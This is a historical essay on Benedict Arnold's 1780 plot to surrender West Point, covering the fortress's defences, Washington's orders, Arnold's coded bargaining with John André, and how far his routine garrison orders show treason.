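# Benedict Arnold at West Point, 1780: a planned surrender carried out through ordinary orders

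## The fortress and its commander before August 1780

Benedict Arnold (1741–1801) was a major general in the Continental Army, the regular American army in the War of Independence. In August and September 1780 he commanded West Point, a fortress on the Hudson River about fifty miles north of New York City, and secretly arranged to surrender it to the British. His orders in those weeks covered ordinary garrison business, such as work parties, repairs and stores, and each had a plausible reason. Three militiamen exposed the plot when they stopped a British officer, Major John André, on a road near Tarrytown and found papers about the fortress in his stockings, most of them in Arnold's handwriting.

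An order to move some men or put off a repair is hard to judge without knowing how the fortress worked, what its commander normally did, and why George Washington, the American commander-in-chief, had given Arnold the post.

### Why the Hudson mattered

Ships could sail up the Hudson from New York to beyond Albany. Farther up, a short overland carry led to Lake George, Lake Champlain and the St Lawrence, and so to Canada. The British took New York City in 1776 and kept it for the rest of the war. If they had also held the river above the city, they could have stopped men and supplies from crossing between New England and the more productive country to the south and west.

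*The Hudson River Defenses at Fortress West Point, 1778-1783* (Cubbison, 2005) explains why West Point was the best place to block the river. A ship heading north had to make a right-angle turn west at Constitution Island, then another north into a gap between two mountains. North winds funnelled through the gap, and the bends created shifting currents. A sailing ship had to slow down and change tack several times in a narrow channel, with high ground for guns on both banks. The surrounding mountains, the Hudson Highlands, had few roads, which made it hard for an army to approach by land from the south.

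### The loss of the forts in 1777

In October 1777, before the Americans fortified West Point, their main defence was a few miles downstream, where Fort Montgomery and Fort Clinton faced each other across a creek and an iron chain stretched over the Hudson below them. General Sir Henry Clinton led a British force up from New York against the forts. (Fort Clinton was named after an American family, not him.) By 1780 he commanded the British army in America, and Arnold bargained with him.

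Cubbison finds several faults in the position. Both forts drew on a single magazine, or powder store, in Fort Montgomery, and nobody had fortified the floating bridge between them. The works were also far too extensive for the garrison, which he reckons had one tenth of the men it needed when the attack came. The British cut the bridge, Fort Clinton ran out of ammunition and fell, and superior numbers overran Fort Montgomery. Wind and tide prevented the American warships above the chain from helping. With nobody left to fire on them, the British quickly broke the chain and sailed on. On the evening of 7 October the small garrison of Constitution Island fired one shot, burned its barracks and left without disabling its cannon.

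Cubbison does not show how he arrived at one tenth, so the figure is best read as "far too few". The order of events matters more than the exact figure. The shortage of men contributed to the loss of the forts, and the chain was useless once they had fallen. Much the same had happened that July at Fort Ticonderoga, on Lake Champlain, where the Americans had blocked the water with a bridge and a barrier of timbers, bolts and double chains. After the garrison withdrew, British gunboats broke through within minutes.

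### How the works at West Point depended on one another

American troops occupied West Point in late January 1778. Thaddeus Kosciuszko, a Polish engineer who had trained in France, directed most of the building over the next two years. The river there is up to 200 feet deep, too deep for the sunken obstacles that had held up the British on the Delaware, so the Americans floated their barrier. A chain about 1,500 feet long ran on log floats from a cove on the west bank to Constitution Island. Cubbison writes that its links were made of iron bar two and a half inches thick. D. Van Nostrand's *Guide to West Point, and the U.S. Military Academy*, an 1867 handbook, gives the thickness as two inches and the weight of each link as about 120 pounds. For at least part of the time, a second floating barrier, a boom of heavy logs, lay about a hundred yards downstream.

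Four batteries (groups of cannon behind a protective wall) covered the chain and boom, two on each side of the river. Fort Arnold, on the bluff above the west bank, could also fire down on both barriers. Cubbison modelled the terrain by computer and found that a ship anywhere along the chain or boom would have come under fire from five directions. Hills hid the batteries from ships until the ships were within range.

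These batteries faced the water and could do little against soldiers coming from behind. One of them, the Chain Battery, had a wall four feet thick, enough to stop musket balls and shot from the smallest cannon but nothing heavier. Louis Duportail, the army's chief engineer, inspected Constitution Island in August 1778 and warned Washington that nothing there would stop the enemy from landing men, seizing the ground and cutting the chain.

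The engineers therefore guarded each position with another on the land side. Fort Arnold, named after Benedict Arnold, protected the western batteries. Fort Putnam stood on a height from which guns could fire down into Fort Arnold, so the Americans had to hold it. The best approach for an attacker was along a ridge running south from Fort Putnam, and a string of smaller works blocked it. Redoubts 1 to 4 stood on higher ground farther out. A redoubt is a small enclosed fort that protects a larger position. Soldiers commonly surrounded one with an abatis, a barrier of felled trees with sharpened branches facing the attacker. Redoubts 5, 6 and 7 served the same purpose on Constitution Island, and two more, the North and South Redoubts, guarded the land approach on the east bank.

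The ground west of the river kept rising for nearly twenty miles, and no American army could have fortified all of it. One hill, Bare Rock Mountain, overlooked Redoubts 1, 2 and 3 from outside the line. British guns there could have made all three impossible to hold, so the engineers planned batteries beside the redoubts to sweep the hilltop.

The outer redoubts were meant to delay the British, and nobody expected them to hold out indefinitely. They had to be strong enough to repel a simple infantry rush and so force the British to prepare a deliberate attack. That would give Fort Putnam and Fort Arnold time to get ready for a siege, and while the British dug trenches and dragged up heavy guns, Washington's field army would march up and attack them. The British never tried such an attack, so the evidence that the design would have worked consists of maps, engineers' letters and modern modelling.

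They could do so only with men in them. The layout let Washington hold the river with a fairly small garrison, often of militia (part-time soldiers whom the states called out for a few months), and take his main army elsewhere, but this left few men to spare. Cubbison estimates that Redoubt 3, with a wall about 130 feet round, needed 130 men with muskets. The everyday guard was far smaller. Orderly books, in which units copied their daily orders, show a lieutenant with 17 men going to the neighbouring Redoubt 2 on 23 June 1780, and a sergeant with six privates staying there under an ensign on 21 July.

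Both entries date from before Arnold took command. Keeping a small guard was not necessarily negligent, because the rest of the garrison could go up to the redoubts when the alarm sounded. But an outer work's strength then depended on the men near enough to reach it in time, and soldiers working a day's march away could not help defend it.

### What the commander did, and what Washington decided

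Washington gave Arnold written instructions on 3 August 1780, and Emerging Revolutionary War's *Arnold’s Treason* (2020) prints the text. The command covered "the Post, and its dependencies", from Fishkill, upriver of West Point, down to King's Ferry, where the army crossed the Hudson between Stony Point and Verplanck's Point. It also included the infantry and cavalry stationed towards the British lines on the east side of the river.

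Much of the job was counting. Officers sent their superiors written counts of men, guns or stores, called returns. Washington wanted an accurate return of the militia as soon as possible, and regular reports as more militia arrived. Food was short, so Arnold was to attend the daily issue of rations often and check it against his returns, which would reveal any unit drawing rations for men it did not have.

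Each fort and redoubt kept its own reserve of provisions in case of a sudden attack. Some stored the food in bomb-proofs, rooms with roofs strong enough to withstand shells. Arnold was to put up sheds at the smaller works without bomb-proofs to protect the food from damp and thieves. He was also to have the provisions inspected often, especially the salted meat.

He was also to continue building and repairing the fortifications as fast as possible. The engineers directed the work, and the garrison did the labour in fatigue parties, groups of soldiers assigned to dig, build or cut wood instead of standing guard.

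Washington also told him to gather all the intelligence he could about the enemy's movements. Contact with the other side was therefore part of the work and did not look suspicious in itself. A general on the edge of British-held territory had good reason to pay informants, issue passes and correspond with people in New York. He also dealt with flags of truce, the recognised signal that let enemies exchange messages or envoys without coming under attack.

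The instructions contain nothing about firewood or guard boats, though no commander on the Hudson could neglect either. A garrison needed wood for cooking all year and for heat from autumn onwards, and it had to be cut and brought in before winter. Guard boats were rowing boats that patrolled the river, mainly at night, to keep enemy vessels from coming up unseen.

All of these jobs drew on the same pool of men. A soldier felling trees, rowing a boat or away with a detachment (a body of troops sent from the garrison on a separate task) was not defending a redoubt. Even an honest commander had to weaken the defence a little every day to keep the place fed, warm and in repair, so it was hard for anyone watching him to tell when he was weakening it too much.

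Washington himself controlled the size and make-up of the garrison. It was to consist of militia from New Hampshire and Massachusetts. Once 1,200 of them had arrived, the New York militia under Colonel Malcom were to leave for the main army. The New Hampshire men were to follow when Massachusetts alone had supplied 1,500. Colonel Livingston's regiment was to stay at Stony Point and Verplanck's Point until further orders. Continental Army recruits who arrived at West Point were to go straight to their regiments. Under these orders, some troops would leave West Point that summer regardless of who commanded it.

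Washington also planned for a British attack. In June 1779 he circulated a general plan for positioning the army, to be varied according to what the enemy did (*George Washington to Henry Knox regarding a possible attack on West Point*). In a July 1779 letter described by the Raab Collection, a manuscript dealer, he told Major General Arthur St. Clair to consult two French engineers about Fort Putnam and to study a long hill in front of it. In June 1780 he expected another British move up the Hudson and sent instructions on safeguarding West Point to Major General Robert Howe, who held the command before Arnold, according to a Library of Congress timeline of Washington's papers. Washington also settled the garrison after Arnold fled, reporting in the letter titled *Washington's Order to Execute Arnold* that four brigades were marching to the Highlands and Major General Nathanael Greene was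 taking over.

The commander had a fairly free hand in the daily running of the fortress. Washington did not list the commander's powers, so their extent has to be inferred from what the instructions leave open. The commander could decide which troops manned which work, how many men went out on fatigue duty and for how long, where the stores were kept, which repairs came first once the engineers had given their advice, and whom to let through the lines. Washington was usually miles away with the main army and learned about most of these decisions, if at all, from the commander's own returns and letters.

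### Why Washington trusted Arnold, and why Arnold was bitter

Arnold had been a merchant and apothecary in New Haven, Connecticut, and proved to be one of the best fighting officers on the American side. American Heritage's *Why Benedict Arnold Did It* (2026) recounts his career in detail. In May 1775 he co-led the party that took Fort Ticonderoga. That autumn he led an expedition through the Maine wilderness to Quebec, lost 40 percent of his men to death or desertion on the way, and was shot in the leg in the failed assault on the city. In October 1776 he lost most of a small, hastily built fleet on Lake Champlain, but building the fleet and fighting with it delayed the British until winter forced them back to Canada. A year later, at the second battle of Saratoga, he led the charge that broke a British redoubt, and a shot shattered his thigh. An entire British army surrendered afterward.

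Congress was slow to reward Arnold. In February 1777 it promoted five officers junior to him to major general, which he took as an invitation to resign. It gave him the rank in May but did not restore his seniority until after Saratoga. Washington had taken his side throughout, and sent the new commission from Valley Forge with the letter *George Washington to Benedict Arnold, 20 January 1778*.

Arnold could no longer ride, so in the spring of 1778 Washington made him military governor of Philadelphia, which the British were about to leave. The post was meant to be quiet, but he was soon in open conflict with Joseph Reed and the Supreme Executive Council, which governed Pennsylvania. They disliked his friendships with Loyalists (Americans who sided with the king) and suspected him of using his office to make money. In February 1779 the council brought eight charges against him. He demanded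 a trial to clear his name and waited most of a year for it.

The court-martial opened at Morristown, New Jersey, in late December 1779, with Robert Howe presiding. In January it convicted Arnold of issuing an improper pass for a merchant ship and using army wagons to haul private goods. DocsTeach, the teaching site of the US National Archives, calls these minor infractions. The court sentenced Arnold to a reprimand from Washington, who delivered it in April 1780. Washington called the pass "peculiarly reprehensible" but kept the rebuke about as mild as he could without insulting the court. Later that month the Board of Treasury ruled that Arnold, who had never received his army pay, owed Congress more than three thousand pounds.

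Arnold had real cause for complaint, but American Heritage, which is generally sympathetic to him, notes that documents found years later showed he had been considerably more dishonest than his accusers suspected. Washington knew none of this and saw him as a crippled hero with quarrelsome enemies in Philadelphia. According to the Clements Library's *Military Secrets*, Washington gave Arnold a draft proclamation to the French Canadians in 1780 so that he could have 500 copies printed. That year Washington also offered him the left wing of the main army for the coming campaign. Arnold, who had been in touch with the British on and off for over a year, preferred West Point.

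### The main events, May 1779 to October 1780

The dates for July and August 1780 come largely from the Clements Library's *Selling West Point*, which draws on Sir Henry Clinton's papers, and from the 30 August instalment of *Arnold's Treason* (2020). Accounts differ on when André came ashore. American Heritage puts his landing shortly after midnight on 23 September. Van Nostrand's guide places his capture two days before Washington reached Arnold's house on 25 September, and André had spent a full day and a second night behind American lines before he was caught. The meeting therefore took place on the night of 21 to 22 September.

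| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May 1779 | Arnold opens secret negotiations with Sir Henry Clinton | American Heritage |
| Late December 1779 | His court-martial opens at Morristown | American Heritage |
| January 1780 | The court convicts him on two minor charges | DocsTeach |
| April 1780 | Washington reprimands him | American Heritage |
| 27 April 1780 | The Board of Treasury rules that he owes Congress money | American Heritage |
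| Mid-June 1780 | Arnold tells André that he expects to command West Point | American Heritage |
| 11–12 July 1780 | A French army under the Comte de Rochambeau arrives at Newport, Rhode Island | Library of Congress |
| 15 July 1780 | Arnold, still in Philadelphia, writes to André with an offer | Clements Library |
| 31 July 1780 | Washington crosses the Hudson at King's Ferry | Clements Library |
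| 3 August 1780 | Washington orders Arnold to take command of West Point | Emerging Revolutionary War |
| 30 August 1780 | Arnold accepts Clinton's final terms | Emerging Revolutionary War |
| 5 September 1780 | Date of the return of West Point's guns that Arnold passes to André | Cubbison |
| 16 September 1780 | Arnold learns Washington's travel plans and sends them to Clinton | American Heritage |
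| 18 September 1780 | Arnold meets Washington, who is on his way to Hartford | American Heritage |
| 21–22 September 1780 | Arnold and André meet by night near Haverstraw | D. Van Nostrand |
| 23 September 1780 | Three militiamen stop André near Tarrytown | D. Van Nostrand |
| 25 September 1780 | Arnold flees to the British sloop *Vulture* | Library of Congress |
| 2 October 1780 | André hangs at Tappan after a board of generals finds him a spy | D. Van Nostrand |
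| Early October 1780 | Greene marches with four brigades to take command at West Point | Washington |

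## The secret bargain and the request for West Point

Arnold began bargaining with the British fifteen months before he took command of West Point. For most of that time he had only information to sell, and Sir Henry Clinton wanted more. The letters from these negotiations remained unpublished among Clinton's papers until the historian Carl Van Doren printed them in 1941.

### The first approach, May 1779

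Early in May 1779 Arnold, then military governor of Philadelphia, sent Joseph Stansbury to New York to offer Arnold's services to the British. Stansbury was a Loyalist who kept a pottery shop in Philadelphia and wrote poetry. According to the Clements Library's *Terms of Betrayal*, he met André at the house of Jonathan Odell, another Loyalist, who later deciphered some of Arnold's letters. André had been running British intelligence for only a few weeks, and he wrote to Clinton about how much the offer surprised him. His surprise makes it unlikely that talks had been going on since 1778, as the Clements Library's *The Death of John André* states.

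In a letter to Stansbury dated 10 May, André said he wanted Arnold to stay in the American service and work secretly for the British. Arnold could report the numbers and positions of troops, the movements of reinforcements and the routes American messages took. He would earn much more if he helped the British defeat American troops or handed troops over to them. André called Arnold "Monk", after the general who turned against Parliament in 1660 and put Charles II on the throne.

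The CIA's *John Andre Case Officer* reconstructs what a British file on Arnold would have contained at this point: his quarrel with Congress, his need for money, and his recent marriage to Peggy Shippen, who probably leaned towards the Loyalists and whom gossip had once linked with André.

Peggy Arnold's role is disputed. Daily Nutmeg's *The Plot Thickens* calls her a co-conspirator who supplied the contacts, while Emerging Revolutionary War finds only circumstantial evidence against her. Some of that evidence is in André's letter, where he suggested that she write to a friend and that Stansbury add a hidden message between the lines. André evidently expected her to help, but his suggestion does not prove that she had agreed to.

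Arnold presented himself to each side as a man of principle. "I want no favor; I ask only justice," he wrote in a letter of complaint that reached Washington in mid-May, after he had approached the British. According to *For Sale* (Mark, 2014), he wrote to the British about reconciliation with England, hatred of the French and an end to a useless war. He may have meant some of it, but he made clear from the start that he expected payment.

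### The cipher and the merchant's letters

To use the cipher, André and Stansbury each needed a copy of the same book. André first chose William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England*. To encode a word, the writer found it in the book and replaced it with three numbers: the page, the line, and the word's place in the line. Anyone trying to decode an intercepted letter would need to know which book the writer had used.

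By July 1780 the correspondents had evidently changed books. In Arnold's letters of that month, "command" is on page 57, "expect" on 105, "general" on 120, "point" on 198 and "you" on 294. The page numbers rise in alphabetical order, which points to a dictionary. The middle number in each code group is nearly always 8 or 9, so it probably marked one of two columns, and the last number the line. When the dictionary lacked the form he needed, Arnold added the ending himself, as in "105.9.5's" for "expects".

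He also disguised the line number by adding seven to it, though he sometimes forgot. He wrote "expect" as 105.9.5 in his letter of 12 July and as 105.9.12 in his letter of 15 July. In a postscript to the second letter, he warned André that he had not added seven in the first.

Anyone who opened a letter written in numbers could see that the writer had something to hide, so André also suggested invisible ink and veiled language, such as news of an old woman's health. Arnold came to rely on the language of trade, writing as a merchant under the name "Moore" or "Gustavus" to a "Mr John Anderson", who was André. These letters could carry less detail than the cipher, because both men had to know beforehand what the terms stood for, but a stranger could read one and find nothing wrong.

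In a disguised letter of 30 August 1780, Arnold accepted the British terms and asked for a meeting. As Emerging Revolutionary War recounts, the courier grew suspicious and took the letter to his neighbour, Major General Samuel Parsons, on 10 September. Parsons thought it was only about merchants and speculators and saw no cause for concern. The letter had therefore reached an American general, although Americana Corner's *Benedict Arnold’s Betrayal Begins* claims that the Americans never captured a message.

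### What Clinton wanted to buy

According to Americana Corner, Arnold sent his first coded message on 21 May 1779 and began supplying figures for the strength of the American forces. He wanted a contract in advance guaranteeing him £10,000. Clinton reasonably doubted him and asked for proof that he could deliver something substantial. An officer in Philadelphia, away from the army's headquarters, mostly had news that was minor or that the British already knew. The news was also hard for Clinton to verify, whereas he could count captured soldiers.

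André then proposed that Arnold instead take a command and let himself be "suprized or cut off", in the spelling that Mark quotes. If the Americans lost 5,000 or 6,000 men in this way, Arnold would be "rewarded with twice as many thousand Guineas". A guinea was worth slightly more than a pound, so the offer came to between £10,500 and £12,600, or about two guineas for each man.

This betrayal would have looked like a defeat. Generals sometimes lost troops to surprise attacks. That July, the Americans under Anthony Wayne took Stony Point from the British in a midnight assault. If Arnold had lost a division in the same way, his superiors might have thought him careless or unlucky. The loss alone would not have proved that he had arranged it, and he could have kept his rank and perhaps done it again.

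Arnold had no such command and did not get one. Mark guesses, plausibly, that the thought of riding and living in camp on a wounded leg put him off. At the end of July 1779, after the loss of Stony Point, André urged him to do more and mentioned West Point for the first time in the correspondence, asking for help with the "procuring of an accurate plan" of the post. Arnold, in Philadelphia, could not supply one. In August the talks stalled over money.

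Over the winter Arnold was busy with his court-martial, and Clinton left to besiege Charleston, South Carolina. Arnold, who had been selling information to the enemy for months, told the court that he had served his country from the start of the war and had "not abandoned" its service since.

### The visit in June and the campaign for the post

Contact resumed in the spring of 1780. On 7 June Arnold wrote to Captain Beckwith, an aide to the general commanding New York in Clinton's absence, that a French fleet and army were on their way. Arnold had learned this while dining with Washington, according to the Clements Library.

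Arnold also gave Stansbury a copy of the proclamation to the French Canadians that Washington had asked him to have printed. Washington and the Marquis de Lafayette, a French officer in the American army, had written it to make Clinton believe that they meant to invade Canada. Arnold's leak at first helped the deception. He undid this in July by telling the British that New York was Washington's first target, and that Canada was only the second choice if too few troops turned up.

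In June Arnold visited West Point on his way to Connecticut and sent the British a description of its weaknesses. He was "greatly disappointed in the works and garrison", and Mark quotes him calling parts of the defences "totally neglected", "wretchedly planned" and "wretchedly executed". Robert Howe was in command at the time, so Arnold cannot have caused the faults he described. But he had reason to exaggerate them, because he would be paid only if Clinton got the fortress, and Clinton was more likely to attack if he thought it was weak. Arnold's report is therefore good evidence that West Point had faults before August, but it is not a reliable guide to how serious they were.

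Arnold was already trying to get the command. He appealed first to Philip Schuyler, a New York politician and a friend of Peggy's, who raised the matter with Washington at Morristown in early May. Schuyler liked the idea of a war hero commanding his state's great fortress. The Arnolds also approached Robert R. Livingston, a lawyer from a powerful Hudson River family, who told Washington that West Point would be in the best hands with Arnold. Both men could support the appointment without knowing about the plot. Washington was worried about the fortress, and wrote to Congress on 25 June about the latest British movements, for which he could find "no satisfactory solution but an enterprise against West point."

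Washington's reply to Livingston is dated 29 June, and accounts differ about what he decided. According to the Clements Library, he agreed that day to give Arnold the post. Mark, who cites the letter, writes that Washington preferred Arnold in the field and put off the decision. Mark's version fits better, because a month later Washington was still offering Arnold a field command.

Arnold talked as if his appointment to West Point were settled. On 8 July he told a friend that he would accept the command, in a letter about his pay that an archive lists as *Benedict Arnold to Titus Homer*. Four days later he told the British much the same. He may have been exaggerating to the British to raise his value, but he had less reason to exaggerate to Homer, so he may have believed that he was sure to get the post.

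### The letters of 12 and 15 July

In *Benedict Arnold Letter to John André, July 12, 1780*, Arnold complained that he had received no answer to his earlier letter and said he expected "soon to command" West Point. Later in the letter he wrote that he had already accepted the command, although nobody had yet appointed him. He said he had accepted it because there he could do the British "the most essential Services" and the post would be his to dispose of.

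Most of all, Arnold wanted to meet an officer he could trust, and he suggested two ways to arrange it. A British officer could let the Americans capture him near West Point and then go home on parole, released on his promise not to fight. Or the British could send an officer already on parole to negotiate a prisoner exchange. Both sides routinely paroled and exchanged prisoners, and the commander at West Point would have had an obvious reason to be involved.

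Arnold also passed on what he knew of Washington's plans. Washington hoped to gather 30,000 troops once the French arrived. Arnold wrote that the American people were tired of the war and that the British had "only to persevere". In return he wanted his fortune secured, compensation for the pay he would give up, and some of the money in advance. The bearer of the letter was to bring back 200 guineas. Arnold did not fully trust this man either, and asked Clinton to threaten him in case he betrayed the secret.

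An undated, unsigned message from the British reached Arnold the next day, 13 July. The Clements Library writes that it did not acknowledge any of the information he had sent. But Arnold summarized it as saying that Sir Henry was obliged to him for intelligence and had full confidence in his sincerity. It evidently did not answer him about money, because he wrote again two days later to set out his price.

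Some of the terms in *Benedict Arnold Letter to John André, July 15, 1780* were insurance against loss. Clinton was to guarantee Arnold's property, which Arnold valued at £10,000, and pay that sum to him or his heirs if he lost the property. In that case, Arnold was also to receive an annual income for life in place of his American pay. He left the amount blank, writing only "hundred pounds" after a dash.

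Arnold thought £20,000 would be "a cheap purchase for an object of so much importance" if he showed Clinton how to "possess himself of West Point, the Garrison, etc." He also asked for £1,000 to go to his agent. He said he would set off for West Point on the 20th and that an interview with a trusted officer was "absolutely necessary to plan matters".

On 24 July André replied that Clinton would pay £20,000 for West Point and 3,000 men. West Point must have accounted for most of that price, because 3,000 soldiers would have brought Arnold only about £6,300 at the rate André had offered the year before. Emerging Revolutionary War adds that Clinton promised £10,000 even if the attempt failed. That claim is harder to accept, because the earlier talks had stalled over money after Arnold demanded a guarantee of the same amount. In his July letter, Arnold asked for £10,000 only to replace property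 he might lose, and a later writer could easily have mistaken that for a promise to pay him even if he failed.

### The wounded leg and the order of 3 August

Arnold did not yet command West Point when Clinton agreed to the price. He met Washington on 31 July as the army was crossing the Hudson at King's Ferry, and Washington offered him a command in the coming attack on New York. The Clements Library describes the command as the light troops, and American Heritage as the left wing of the army. Either would have been an honour for an officer who had recently been reprimanded. It would also have given Arnold troops to lose in battle, as André had proposed in 1779. But the British had now agreed to buy West Point, although Arnold did not know this yet, and a field command would have kept him away from the fortress.

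Arnold pleaded that his leg made him unfit for the field. Americana Corner's *Arnold's Scheme Goes Awry* reports that Washington, who remembered him as his most aggressive battlefield commander, was shocked and pointed out that the wound was three years old. Arnold did not give way. The injury was real and had led Washington to send him to Philadelphia in 1778, so the excuse was hard to challenge. Mark, however, writes that Arnold rode some ten miles in September to arrange his meeting with André.

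Americana Corner gives another reason for the appointment. On 3 August Washington learned that the French would not join a campaign that summer, so he called off the attack. With no battle to fight, he could spare Arnold, who he felt had earned an easier post. That would explain why Washington changed his mind within three days. It would also mean that the plot depended partly on luck, since Arnold's injured leg and the recommendations had not been enough to persuade Washington before then.

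Washington signed the order at Peekskill that same day. It put Arnold in charge of the fortress and its upkeep, and also of bringing militia there. The New Hampshire and Massachusetts men were to assemble at Claverack, farther up the Hudson, where Arnold was to supply them with food and bring them down as fast as they arrived.

### What Arnold knew, and when

André's acceptance took a month to reach Arnold. The Clements Library dates its arrival to 24 August, which fits Arnold's reply of 30 August. He therefore spent the first three weeks of his command not knowing whether Clinton would pay for what he had offered.

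Arnold did not know until 24 August what the British would pay and what they expected in return, so an order he gave on 10 August cannot have been made to fulfil a bargain he knew was settled. It may still have served the plot. He had named his price in July and had lobbied since the spring for command of West Point, which he meant to sell, so he had every reason to prepare for a favourable answer. An early date therefore does not show that an order was honest. By 24 August he could hardly withdraw, because the British held enough of his letters to expose him.

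The terms also gave Arnold a reason to keep soldiers at West Point, because Clinton was paying for 3,000 men as well as the fortress. Washington's order provided for as few as 1,500 Massachusetts militia once the other states' men had left, besides Livingston's regiment down the river and the troops posted towards the British lines. Sending too many men away would make the fortress easier to take, but it might leave Arnold with fewer than 3,000 prisoners to deliver.

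## Arnold's orders in August and September 1780

Sir Henry Clinton was paying for 3,000 men as well as the fortress, so Arnold had reason to keep his soldiers nearby but unable to fight together.

According to Jared Sparks's *Life and Treason of Benedict Arnold* (1835), this is roughly what Arnold and André settled on for the day of the attack. Sparks, an American historian, had worked through Washington's manuscripts and the British government's correspondence. If he was right, Arnold had less need to reduce the garrison beforehand. An August order that took men off the walls may have been part of the plot or ordinary garrison business.

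The evidence about those earlier orders is uneven. Several letters have firm dates, and Sparks describes in detail the instructions meant to get André through the American lines. The better-known charge, that Arnold weakened the garrison and fortifications, is supported by much less detail.

### What Washington decided

The small garrison was largely Washington's policy. When Arnold hinted in June that West Point would suit him, Washington was surprised that such an energetic officer wanted it. According to Sparks, he told Arnold that West Point would need only a small garrison because the main army would protect it on the New York side. In August the army recrossed the Hudson at King's Ferry and camped around Tappan for several weeks, with its left wing near Dobbs Ferry. A British force marching up the west bank would have run into it. Ships could still have sailed past, and the army would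 then have had to march more than twenty miles north to help the fortress.

Washington also cut the number of militia. In late August he was hoping for French reinforcements, but then learned that a key division was delayed in France and that the British had scattered an American force near Camden, South Carolina. He responded by dismissing northern militia to save supplies and directing more troops to the south, according to a summary in University of Virginia Press' *The Papers of George Washington*. The summary does not break the militia down by post, so it is unclear how many of Arnold's men left. Any who did left for a reason unrelated to the plot, and a loyal commander would also have had to let them go.

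### Headquarters, a map and a list of spies

Arnold set up his headquarters at Robinson's House, two or three miles below West Point on the opposite bank. It was a reasonable place from which to run the whole command, because Fishkill, Verplanck's Point and the cavalry outposts were all on that side of the river. Mark notes that Arnold's predecessor had used the same house. The choice looks suspicious with hindsight because it put Arnold across the river from his own forts and, as Mark also points out, gave him a good escape route.

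The army was already using the house. *Historic Structures Report Logistical and Quartermaster Operations at Fortress West Point, 1778-1783* (Cubbison, 2006) places the garrison's first hospital there. In July 1779 the army arranged for sloops to carry the sick across the Hudson on Mondays and Thursdays, because open boats left them too exposed.

Within days of arriving, Arnold asked Washington for a map of the country between West Point and New York, especially the east side. Mark also connects this request with a possible escape. The request is weak evidence of that, because Washington had just put Arnold in charge of the troops on the east side as far as the British lines, and any new commander there would have wanted a map.

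Arnold's request to Lafayette is harder to defend. As he was leaving the army for the Highlands, Arnold told Lafayette that reports from Lafayette's spies in New York might travel faster through West Point, and asked for the spies' names and addresses. Speed was a sensible reason to offer a new route, but Arnold did not need the names to forward sealed reports. With the names, he could have betrayed the spies to the British.

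Lafayette refused to name his spies to Arnold. Sparks writes that Lafayette felt bound in honour not to reveal them to anyone, and that he understood Arnold's purpose only after the treason became known. He would have refused an honest general too, so his refusal protected the spies even though he suspected nothing.

### Wood, work parties and outposts

Writers commonly accuse Arnold of scattering the garrison on errands while the fortifications deteriorated. Mark says Arnold was destroying West Point "brick by brick" by slowing the building of new defences and weakening the existing ones, while taking care to look busy. Mark cites a biography of Colonel John Lamb, who served under Arnold, but does not identify a particular order or say how many men it affected. In his account of the surrender plan, Sparks writes that Arnold had prepared for it by "previous movements", but does not list them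 there.

The charge may well be true, but it needs numbers to support it, because sending soldiers out to work was normal. West Point was a supply depot for the main army as well as a fortress. Cubbison lists bake ovens, docks and ferries, forges, wagon and forage yards, animal pens and a wood yard that held both firewood and building timber. All of this needed labour, and some of the work took men far from the redoubts. In December 1781, more than a year after Arnold had fled, Captain Niven of the Engineers estimated that a new hospital would need 50,000 shingles. He proposed to cut the timber for its frame behind Newburgh, several miles upriver, at places up to four miles inland.

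The Americans removed the great chain each winter to protect it from ice and refloated it in spring. Hudson Valley Magazine's *Remembering the Revolution* (2005) reports that Robert Howe and Brigadier General John Paterson, who commanded at West Point itself, tried and failed to refloat it on 1 April 1780. They succeeded on 5 April with the labour of the whole garrison, under Kosciuszko's supervision. Howe and Paterson presumably left the land side almost unguarded during the work, and they had good reason to, since the chain was useless on shore.

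Sending out woodcutters in August is therefore poor evidence of treason by itself. It would help to know how many men Arnold sent compared with Howe, how long he kept them out, and whether they could get back to the redoubts after an alarm. If he doubled the number of woodcutters while the garrison was shrinking, or sent them a day's march away when there was wood closer by, the order would be hard to excuse. If he sent about as many as Howe had, he was probably just collecting wood.

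Fishkill belonged to Arnold's command and needed some troops whoever was in charge. Soldiers there, like those at the other outposts, were too far away to man a redoubt at short notice, but they were still part of West Point and its dependencies and could have been included in a surrender. A detachment to Fishkill was therefore more useful to Arnold than one to the main army. The order also looked less suspicious, because on paper he still had the men.

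### Repairs, supplies and true complaints

On 22 August Arnold wrote to George Clinton, the American governor of New York (not Sir Henry Clinton). The Henry Ford museum's record, *Letter from Benedict Arnold to George Clinton, Governor of New York*, describes the letter as a request for permission to make repairs at West Point, but says Arnold intended to weaken the fort and surrender it.

Arnold did intend to surrender West Point, but his request to the governor does not show that. Washington had told him on 3 August to keep building and repairing as fast as possible, so he hardly needed the governor's permission to begin. More likely he needed something the state could provide, such as labour, wagons or materials. An honest commander with unfinished works and too few men would have asked the governor for the same things.

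Repairs can temporarily weaken a fort, because workmen may have to open a wall before rebuilding it and soldiers carrying timber are not on guard. If Arnold had started several repairs at once and finished none, West Point would have been worse off than if he had left it alone. The museum's record does not describe any work he carried out this way.

Arnold wrote to the governor two days before he learned that Sir Henry had accepted his price. He may have meant the letter as preparation for the surrender, but he may also have been doing his job because that kept him in command.

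The following day he wrote a three-page letter to Greene, which SNAC's *Autograph letter signed*, an entry in an online catalogue of archives, describes as concerning the financial grievances of the army. Arnold had a real grievance of his own about money, or at least one he had pressed for years. According to Sparks, he had written to Congress after his June visit to West Point, saying that it owed him four years' pay and asking for four months of it to buy horses and camp equipment so that he could take the field. The reason he gave was false, because he was then seeking a post that would not require him to take the field.

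When Arnold complained about West Point in August, he could point American officials to the same faults he had reported to the British in June, this time as a reason to send help. The faults were real, and any officer who inspected the works would have seen them.

This made the complaints good cover, because they left a record of a commander who saw the problems and tried to fix them. If West Point had fallen, he could have pointed to that record and blamed the people who had sent him too little. He also risked little by asking, since the states and Congress were short of everything and much of what he requested was unlikely to arrive.

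Even supplies that arrived could help the plot. Sparks explains that Sir Henry expected Washington and the French to attack New York and to store provisions for the campaign at West Point. He originally planned to wait until the stores were full and the two armies were on the move, then take the fortress. Washington would have had to retreat, leaving the French troops on Long Island without support. Sir Henry gave up waiting in September, when Admiral Sir George Rodney reached New York with a fleet and an attack on the city became unlikely. Until then, a traitor who could hand over the stores with the fort had reason to ask for more food and powder, just as a loyal commander supplying the garrison did.

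### The chain and the missing link

Arnold also told the British in a letter that a well-loaded ship could break the chain, according to Historical Marker Project's *The Great Chain*. The marker does not date the letter, which may have been the report he sent after visiting West Point in June. The Royal Navy never tried to break the chain, so nobody knows whether he was right.

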